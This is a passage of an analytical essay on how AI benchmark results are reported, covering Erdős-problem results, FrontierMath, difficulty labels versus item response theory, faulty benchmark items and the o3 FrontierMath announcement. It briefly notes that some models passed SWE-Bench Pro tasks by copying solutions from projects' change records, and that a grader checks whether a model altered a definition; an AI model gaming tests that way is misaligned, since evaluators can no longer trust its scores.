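
These shares assume that each of the 372 groups corresponds to one of the 4,000 problems, which may not be exactly right. At least one result, the most celebrated paper in the release, also did not come from the standard procedure, according to OpenAI. Leech and colleagues infer that OpenAI used far more computing power for it.

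That paper also shows why a tally should not simply mark down partial results. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, that none of them has a real part above 7/8. This partial result matters more than hundreds of the full solutions. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who proved it would get an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

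The release was a large improvement on August, but it left questions open. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists the information the company published about its methods, which includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and statistics about the number of problems attempted. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that average leaves out the failures. If the failures took as long, the model used about 32 hours for each result and 51 for each full solution.

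The total of 4,000 also counts problems, not attempts. If the model had several tries at each problem, then 9.3% is its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, and readers would need to know k. A total does not show whether a particular conjecture was among the failures, which would matter to someone about to spend a year on that conjecture or $2,000 asking a model about it.

Henry Wilton, a mathematician who cares about more than a dozen of the problems on the list, complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, that OpenAI had not shared how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. The figure of 4,000 partly shows how often the model failed. How OpenAI chose the problems matters just as much, because a success rate on problems chosen to suit the model can't be compared with a rate on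 problems chosen for their importance. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without knowing how OpenAI chose both sets, a reader can't tell whether the model did worse in October or the problems were harder.

Naming the solved problems let people check each proof right away, which they couldn't have done with only a percentage. Within four days, OpenAI's public log showed three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired.

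### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

Bloom had long criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. He made exceptions for problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183, which were famous and had been the subject of many papers.

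In August 2026 he and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark intended to meet these criticisms. From the 652 open problems, Bloom picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult. He required that a solution to any of them, if found by a person, be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He set no target number and no upper limit on difficulty. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

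Bloom also tried to make the problems independent, so that solving one would not immediately solve another. The exception is the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three, so that one proof could add 4 points to a score out of 100.

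Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model must prove or disprove it. For 50 of the 68, Adamczewski and Bloom took the statement from Google DeepMind's collection. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each translation. The model works alone and offline, with mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A separate program checks that the proof is valid and that it proves the original statement, in case the model has changed a definition.

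Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. Astra disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247 in 16 hours. Those costs cover only the two successes. A whole run costs about $20,000, so the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000.

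With this method, a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, sometimes because Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument uses. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability.

Taken alone, 2 out of 68 against 0 out of 68 is weak evidence that Astra is the better model. If two successes fell at random among the 136 attempts, both would go to Astra about a quarter of the time. Knowing which problems Astra solved makes the evidence much stronger, because Adamczewski and Bloom tried those problems again. Astra disproved problem 74 in all five further attempts, each for less than $300, while the other four models had failed in all four of their combined attempts. If all nine attempts had been equally likely to succeed, all five successes would have gone to Astra only once in 126 times. The further attempts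 varied in budget and set-up, so the comparison is imperfect, but a reader with only the percentages could not have made it.

### The success that didn't count

Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the benchmark run, probably the most interesting of all. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom's software had used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the real ones. When they recalculated, they found that this solution, to problem 1, had cost $405, which was over the limit, so they left it out of the score.

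Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Take a set of n whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. How small can the largest number be? The powers of two work. In {1, 2, 4, 8} every selection has its own total, and the largest number is half of 2⁴. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} does slightly better, with 7 in place of 8. Erdős conjectured that there is a limit to such savings, so that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ:

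$$\max A \ge c \cdot 2^n \quad \text{for some constant } c > 0.$$

Before Astra, the best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that a suitable choice of set can make it arbitrarily small.

Excluding this result from the score was correct, because the budget should apply even to impressive answers. But a reader who saw only the 3% would never learn that the model had settled what is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, going $105 over budget to do so. Adamczewski and Bloom reported the result separately, with the price.

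They reported their further attempts in the same way. With larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

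All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. Astra attempted 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

The failures are informative, though less than they may seem. The model solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. By the calculation used earlier for small tiers, a problem that it failed to solve in three attempts could still have a 63% chance of being solved on the next. It is accurate to describe such a problem as "unsolved in three attempts at about this price", but calling it "beyond the model" would go too far.

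### Three per cent, 5 of 68 and 17 of 68

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists every conjecture that anyone has solved, with or without AI. By 29 October the list had 17 entries, many of them from OpenAI's release earlier that month. So three different figures, all correct, were circulating for the same benchmark.

| Figure | Who solved them | Conditions | Question it answers |
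|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 68 (3%) | GPT-6 Astra | One attempt each, at most $300 | How does this model compare with others on equal terms? |
| 5 of 68 (7%) | GPT-6 Astra | Repeated attempts, larger budgets, over $220,000 in total | What can this model solve if someone keeps trying? |
| 17 of 68 (25%) | Anyone | No common limit | How much of the list is no longer open? |

Only the 3% allows a fair comparison between models, because Epoch AI did not give the other models the same further attempts. The 5 of 68 is a minimum, since spending another $200,000 might have produced a sixth solution. The 17 of 68 describes the state of mathematics, not any model's score. It can be reported per problem but not per attempt, because nobody knows how many people tried the other 51, with which tools or at what expense.

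Errors come from using one in place of the other. A headline that AI "scores 25%" on FrontierMath Erdős would wrongly imply that one system did the work of several systems and possibly some people. A headline in November that AI can solve only 3% of these problems would present a result obtained under a $300 spending limit as the most AI can do.

### What is an attempt?

Developers can't count every attempt without deciding what an attempt is, which can be hard. Price's method was to ask a chatbot for a solution, give the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until he had something that looked workable. Twelve rounds could count as one attempt or 12. Companies automate the same process, and an AI agent may hand parts of a problem to other agents that each try many ideas.

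Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the question of what counts as an attempt by defining it as a budget. Whatever the model does with its $300 and 72 hours is one attempt. That works for a single tester, and a developer can do the same by reporting the total spent on all problems, including the unsolved ones.

Counting every attempt isn't possible when anyone can try the problems. Most of the new Erdős results in early 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots, as Bloom noted with surprise. Nobody will ever count the failed attempts by other hobbyists, so the honest entry under "attempts" for these results is "unknown", and no success rate can be calculated from them. A company can count the attempts behind the results it releases because it has the records.

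### Published items leak

A more serious objection is that publishing a benchmark's items spoils them, because later models may learn the answers in training, as leading models did with some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

The answer to an open problem cannot leak until somebody finds it. No proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known in August 2026, and as of 29 October the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model that Epoch AI had tested was June. A conjecture loses this protection once it is solved. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop every conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

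This keeps the comparison fair but uses up the benchmark, starting with the problems that models can solve. A model trained on everything published by the end of October 2026 would have 51 conjectures left. If it could have solved all 17 of the others without help, plus three of the 51, it would score 6% instead of the 29% it would have scored on the full list. GPT-6 Astra's score would fall from 3% to zero on the same 51, because every conjecture it solved is among the 17 removed. Scores on the shrinking list would be comparable with each other but not with earlier scores.

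For a benchmark of questions with known answers, the leak is a reason to withhold the questions but not the results. An evaluator can number the items and publish which ones each model solved, how many attempts it had, and each item's difficulty label. That would have revealed the overlap between GPT-5 Pro's two runs without disclosing any problems. It loses the other benefit of a list, because outsiders can't judge the importance of an item they can't read.

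Even an open problem offers only partial protection. A model can't have memorised a proof that doesn't exist, but it may have read everything needed to assemble one. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may solve a famous problem. Experts still have to judge how new a solution is, which takes time.

### Long lists go unread

Bloom himself describes papers of 100 to 200 pages whose proofs AI has generated, checked and written up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he told Quanta Magazine. In his lecture, Tao predicts the same on a larger scale, with proofs arriving faster than people can verify them, explain them or work them into textbooks. Wilton expected the October papers in his own field to take months to go through. The objection is that if experts can't keep up with 722 papers, a list of 372 results and some 3,600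 failures will help nobody.

Part of this objection applies to the proofs, not the list. A row with a problem's name, its status, the number of attempts and the cost takes a few seconds to read, and most readers will look up only the rows they care about. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, went straight to the section on group theory and saw that it listed almost all the major open problems in his field, which he could not have learned from an average. A program can also turn a list into a percentage, a set of tier scores or an ability estimate, but nobody can recover the list from any of those.

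The other part of the objection is right, and a longer list doesn't answer it. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still have to work out what it means. Tao proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified it. Applied strictly, his rule would have held back much of the October release. But the rule concerns what should count as a contribution to mathematics, and a verified proof that nobody yet understands is still a solved item when measuring what a model can do. Tao also asks for places to publish negative and partial results, so he wants more failures reported.

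A short list chosen in advance is the practical compromise. One expert chose 68 problems out of 652, and a reader can get through their one-line descriptions in ten minutes.

### Importance is a matter of opinion

Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and say that it leans towards Bloom's favourite topics as well as Erdős's. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and one new insight might conceivably settle all seven. Carlo Pagano, who worked with Google DeepMind on the Erdős problems, told Scientific American that as a benchmark they were "not great in some sense" and that he wanted tests on problems of broader interest. Other measures of importance also have flaws. Erdős's prizes reflect one man's opinion, and the claim that the October release solved 90 of the "top 500" open problems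 in mathematics relies on a ranking made by AI.

A plain percentage also depends on this judgement, but when the problems are named, readers can at least make their own. A reader who thinks Sidon sets are overrepresented can remove those seven rows and recount. Bloom also chose the problems before any model had run, so he couldn't favour those a particular model would solve.

Prior effort is easier to agree on than importance, because anyone can look up how many papers have addressed a problem and what partial results they reached. But that record shows how people did, and models may do differently. For example, Bloom picked all 68 conjectures because they seemed difficult, and GPT-6 Astra disproved one in five hours for $47.

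## Do people and models find the same items hard?

The conjecture that Astra disproved for $47 was hard by one standard and easy by another, and anyone who reports results by difficulty has to choose between the two. Difficulty tiers are mostly based on what people find hard, while item response theory (IRT) estimates difficulty from which models solved which items. To claim that a model "solves hard problems" is to assume that the standards agree, because readers take the claim to mean both that the problems would defeat most people and that the model can handle anything easier.

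In the hundred-item example, model B solved two of the ten very hard items but failed 15 of the 60 easy ones. B may be careless, or the people who labelled the items may have judged difficulty by a standard that doesn't fit B, so that some of the "easy" items are hard for models.

Researchers usually measure agreement between two difficulty rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

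### Right on average, often wrong about single items

In an early large study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that items harder for people were generally harder for models too. The team tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They estimated the percentage of people who would fail each item from features such as the number of carries in a sum, and checked these estimates against a survey. Models succeeded less often as the estimated percentage rose. But they still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones.

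Those models are long obsolete, and the ratings record what people expected to be hard. More recent comparisons, which rank individual items, found much weaker agreement. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest IRT formula to estimate item difficulty in six datasets, with results from more than 4,300 models for each. It compared these estimates with human-based measures such as school grade, number of reasoning steps and answer length. *RIDE* (2025) compared ratings of competition mathematics problems on the Art of Problem Solving scale with IRT difficulties from 35 models.

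| Items | Human-based measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| Competition mathematics, in *RIDE* | Contest rating | 0.34 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | Length of answer | −0.28 |

The 0.56 and 0.49 are the highest correlations Kordi and colleagues found. Most of their measures are stand-ins for human difficulty, which weakens the study as evidence about people. A long answer isn't necessarily a hard one, and nobody counted how many people solved each item. One dataset, ARC, has experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard, and those correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. But ARC contains only school science questions, and their narrow range of difficulty would lower any correlation.

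On LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high's success rate fell with each harder tier. This is compatible with a correlation of only 0.34, because a tier's success rate is an average over many items. It can fall steadily from tier to tier even when the labels put many individual items in the wrong order.

*The Shared Word* (2026) grouped 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. The model Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that all three judgments got wrong, then 26%, 37% and 47% as the number of correct judgments rose. It still failed more than half of the puzzles that all three judgments got right. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three judgments got wrong. Manual inspection of those 43 puzzles found no single cause.

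### Hard for people, easy for models

Some questions are hard for people only because few have read the relevant source. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and according to Epoch AI they require graduate-level expertise or highly specialised knowledge. No one person could answer more than a small part of it. A model trained on a wide range of text in all those subjects has an advantage that has little to do with reasoning.

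*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". The totals don't show how much of the rise came from knowing more and how much from reasoning better. The refined version, HLE-Diamond, lets researchers look at the two separately, because half of its 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

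Long calculations can also be harder for people than for models that can run code. A person adding up a long column of figures gets tired and drops a digit, while a model can write a program to do the sum. On FrontierMath, models can run Python as they work, so a problem that takes a mathematician two days because it has hundreds of cases to check may require only one good idea and a short program from a model.

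Models can also guess an answer without proving it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a model gets its point for a correct final answer, often a whole number. Suppose a problem asks for the number of ways to cover a strip 2 squares wide and 50 long with dominoes. A program can count the ways for strips of length 1 to 5 and get 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Each number after the second is the sum of the previous two, so the model can continue the pattern and get the correct answer, 20,365,011,074, without showing why the pattern holds.

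Such guesses can fail. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a line, the largest possible number of regions inside goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 as points are added, but the next number is 31, not 32. A proof would rule out that kind of error, and producing one is often the hardest part for people. The same question can therefore be much easier for a model on FrontierMath than on a benchmark that demands a proof in Lean.

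### Easy for people, hard for models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for the opposite kind of item. Their benchmark, mostly the work of Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts that should be simple for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

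The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, word order or details of the picture but keep the same logic. Four people tried each original with pen and paper, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them succeeded. A typical answer took about a minute.

Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models six attempts at every prompt. The top five models solved 96% to 98% of prompts in a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would succeed on all 16 tries if it had four at each of the four prompts in a family. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

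If the five models' failures had been random and spread evenly over all the prompts, only about 60% of families would have passed all 16 tries. The actual figure is higher because a model tends to fail the same prompt repeatedly. But failing one prompt is a poor predictor of failing the other three in its family. A person would have given all four prompts in one spatial reasoning family the same difficulty label, yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together had 11 failures in 324 attempts.

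People and models also did badly on different kinds of task. On the 315 originals first collected, people were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). On the 136 originals that remained after checking, models scored 98% on mathematics and algorithms and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the hardest categories for models.

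The −0.64 figure shouldn't be applied to other benchmarks, because the way the prompts were chosen was bound to produce many disagreements between people and models. Every original prompt had to look easy for people and make at least one of five models fail. The design does show that such prompts still exist, since nearly all of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting them.

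The exam also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions that were kept right, which is less than the top models scored on the whole set. Even that figure overstates human accuracy, because original questions that two or more people got wrong had been dropped. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 answers in a row right. If human errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would do so about 21% of the time.

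### Models disagree with each other

An item's IRT difficulty describes how a whole group of models did on it, so it may be wrong for any one of them. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives and Smaug was better at logical deduction.

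Another pair of models scored 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous changes to names. One did about 30 points better than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C. An item's difficulty for these models therefore depended partly on the letter of its correct answer, which a human labeller would not think to record.

Even for a single model, changing the reasoning effort can reverse which kinds of items are harder. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded on all 16 tries in 97.5% of the mathematical and algorithmic families in Humanity's First Exam and 69.9% of the vision families. At low effort, the figures were 55.1% and 66.8%.

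### The hardest items are often broken

An item that no model solves may have a wrong answer key, and this becomes more likely as models improve. If five items on a hundred-item benchmark have wrong keys and no one ever gets a point for them, the highest possible score is 95%.

| Sound items solved, out of 95 | Score | Failures on sound items | Failures on faulty items | Share of failures due to faults |
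|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48% | 47 | 5 | 10% |
| 76 | 76% | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| 90 | 90% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 94 | 94% | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| 95 | 95% | 0 | 5 | 100% |

Five faulty items hardly matter to a model that scores 48%. For a model that scores 94%, they account for five failures out of six, and anyone who studies those failures to find the model's limits will mostly be studying the benchmark's mistakes. More generally, if a share f of items is faulty,

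$$\text{score} = (1-f)\,s + f\,g,$$

where s is the model's success rate on sound items and g is its chance of getting the point on a faulty one. With f at 5% and g at zero, a model that halves its failures on sound items from 4% to 2% raises its score only from 91.2% to 93.1%. Its apparent failure rate falls by about a fifth. A score above 95% would also be suspicious, because the model could reach it only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

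Audits suggest that 5% is optimistic. Developers had screened all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for faults, but OpenAI later examined 138 that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, according to Useful Machines. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even though the review covered only tasks o3 had trouble with.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Some tests required details that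 the instructions never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a model scoring 80.3% fails about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review rejected, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers rejected. Tests that checked too little explain some of these passes, but this was the main fault in too few tasks to explain them all. A model can also pass an overly strict test by luck, or because it has seen the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past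 changes.

Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but many of them contained errors too. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Errors were about as common in the tiers people consider easier as in the hardest, Tier 4. But Epoch AI removed 14% of the problems in Tier 4 and less than 2% of those in the other tiers. Some of the corrections may not have changed an answer, but where the old answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly got no point, which made the problem look harder than it was.

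*HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit and revision of Humanity's Last Exam, sorts that benchmark's faults by whether they lie in the question, the answer or the worked solution. Some questions lack a condition needed to answer them, or rest on theory that later results have overturned. Some answers are wrong, vague or incomplete. Faults in questions and answers distort the score, but a bad worked solution does not if its final answer is right.

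The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released a refined version called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 on it in October 2026, and the model scored 68%. That score isn't comparable with scores on the original exam, because HLE-Diamond has a different mix of questions and fewer faults.

Kelly and colleagues faced the same problem, since a search for easy questions that models fail also turns up bad questions. Of the 251 families whose originals passed the human test, they threw out 115 after checking for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task. Without that work, the results would have been almost meaningless for the strongest models, since GPT-6.2 Astra fails only about 2% of attempts. In a later check of the 18 models' wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.2 flagged only 3% as possibly right.

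### Finding faulty items from the results

Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, but a response matrix can help reviewers choose which items to check first. On a sound item, stronger models do better than weaker ones. If the answer key for a four-option question is wrong, weak models match the key about 25% of the time by guessing, while strong models may match it only 5% of the time because they usually choose the correct answer.

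Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this pattern into a test. They used results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, some of which ask which of several responses is best. After estimating each model's ability, they fitted a curve to each item twice. In one fit, a model of unlimited ability always matches the key, so its upper limit d is 1. In the other it never does, so d is 0. They then compared how well the two curves explain the results:

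$$\Delta = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1),$$

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood, a measure of fit. A positive Δ means that better models are more likely to reject the key, so the item needs checking.

Of the 200 items with the highest Δ, 95% were judged to have wrong labels. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgments by combining the opinions of several strong models, so the 95% measures agreement with other AI models more than with human experts. A simpler method, which looks for items where the ten best models disagree with the key, was right 91.5% of the time, so evaluators can get most of the benefit without fitting an IRT model.

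One reward model, a program that scores other models' answers during training, matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

The method works worst on items that every model fails, which are the ones that matter most at the frontier. Strong and weak models do not differ on these items, and Land and Bikel left them out of the fit. They looked at these items separately, because unanimous disagreement with an answer key is a sign that the key may be wrong. Someone who understands the subject still has to decide whether the key is wrong or the problem is beyond every model.

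### What each kind of label supports

Human labels are good enough for broad tiers within one subject, such as contest mathematics or programming, where average success has generally fallen as the labels get harder. They poorly predict whether a model will solve a particular item, and they are even less reliable across subjects, as the vision results show. They do describe what people find hard, as Sun and colleagues note of the labels on MATH and GPQA. It is fair to report that a model solved eight problems that experts rated very hard, if the experts rated them before the model attempted them and the problems are sound. Concluding that the model can also solve easier problems requires a separate test.

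Difficulty estimates from model results better predict how other models will do. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten groups by IRT difficulty and tested newer models not used in the estimates. Accuracy fell as the groups got harder. But these estimates depend on which models took the test and how the evaluator ran them, and broken items get rated as hard. The estimates also don't justify assuming that success on hard items carries over to easy ones. When Kordi and colleagues trained models only on the hardest items, performance on the easiest often failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

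When items have both labels, the ones where the labels disagree are the most important to check. If models solve an item that experts consider very hard, its answer may have leaked or may be easy to guess. The item itself may be faulty if models fail it but people find it easy. The spatial puzzle that 15 of 18 models failed had passed a manual check for clear wording and a correct answer, so the failures probably reflect a real weakness in the models.

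## Have headline figures misled?

News reports about benchmarks usually give one number and no difficulty labels. Some of these numbers have made AI look better than it was, and others worse. The best-documented exaggeration is OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024.

### A quarter of FrontierMath

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. According to QbitAI, Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems, called them extremely challenging and thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest tier for several years. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

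On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said on a livestream that every other model was below 2%, and that o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". This means OpenAI let o3 use an unusually large amount of computing on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, quotes him.

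About 25% of FrontierMath was at the level of olympiads or undergraduate courses, about 50% was of middling difficulty and about 25% was research-level, so models with very different abilities could score 25%. This breakdown became widely known only after o3's score was announced. Until then, anyone who had heard Tao's opinion could easily conclude that o3 was solving a quarter of the research-level problems that had impressed him.

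| Possible model | Easiest quarter | Middle half | Hardest quarter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves only the easiest problems | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Does worse as problems get harder | 60% | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| Does equally well everywhere | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

OpenAI did not say which row was closest to o3's results.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it that month and measured a score of about 10%, which it published on 18 April according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

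### Difficulty, conditions and money

The December announcement had three separate faults, and fixing any one of them would have left the other two.

OpenAI could have shown how difficult the problems o3 solved in its test were by reporting a separate result for each of the three tiers. Customers still would not have known that the version they could buy would solve fewer problems.

That second problem came from the test conditions. The drop from 25% to 10% is about four standard errors, so it wasn't chance. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had made the released o3 cheaper to run and more generally useful than the December version. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may also have used better software around the model, more computing power, or an older set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch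 AI used.

The change in problems can't easily explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on the older set of 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If all 180 stayed in the benchmark when it grew to 300, and o3 solved none of the new ones, it would still have scored 15%.

OpenAI did give some warning. Chen mentioned the settings, and the company's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's April result. But the comparison with other models was still lopsided, because o3 ran with a great deal of computing while its rivals had ordinary runs. The announcement implied that o3 solved more than 12 times as many problems as the earlier models, but by Epoch AI's figures the released o3 solved about five times as many.

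The remaining fault was undisclosed funding and access. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but the public learned this only on the day o3 was announced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could name the company. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. Epoch AI also didn't explain at first that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. By 21 January, Fortune (2025) was describing "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

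OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The Decoder quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as saying he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen. Hidden funding is a good reason to want an independent test, but it isn't evidence that the score was wrong.

Results from a later model are mildly reassuring. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three (11%) of the 28 private Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and five (25%) of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, a higher score on those problems would be more likely. But the samples are small, and the results are not direct evidence about o3.

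### o3-mini and the hardest tier

Many people suspected that o3 had solved only the easy problems. OpenAI never published o3's results by tier, but it published a Tier 3 result for o3-mini, a smaller model released in early 2025. With high reasoning effort and a Python tool, o3-mini solved more than 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of those in Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time.

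| Model | Tester | Score on FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 version | OpenAI | 25.2% |
| o3, released version | Epoch AI | about 10% |
| o3-mini, high effort, with Python | OpenAI | over 32% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Epoch AI | 11% |

A model that solved only the easiest quarter couldn't score 32%. If Tier 3 made up a quarter of the problems, o3-mini's success rate on the other tiers must have been about 33%:

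$$\frac{32 - 0.25 \times 28}{0.75} \approx 33.$$

So the model did almost as well on problems experts considered research-level as on the rest. At least in OpenAI's test, the suspicion was wrong about o3-mini, which makes it less likely to be right about o3.

In Epoch AI's own test, by contrast, o3-mini at medium effort solved far more of Tier 1 than of Tiers 2 and 3. One explanation for the difference is that extra computing helps most on hard problems. Glazer said that in the high-scoring run the model reasoned at great length and often caught its own mistakes, and that no publicly available setting would produce such a score. Another explanation is that many Tier 3 problems required advanced knowledge but had answers that a model could calculate or guess. These explanations could both be true, and the published scores aren't enough to distinguish them. The Tier 3 figure is also imprecise.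 If OpenAI used the older set, it is based on about 45 problems, and the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 41%.

A tier score needs a description of the test as much as an overall score does. Without one, o3-mini's 28% on Tier 3 could mislead a customer more than its 32% overall, because the Tier 3 score sounds like a measure of research ability.

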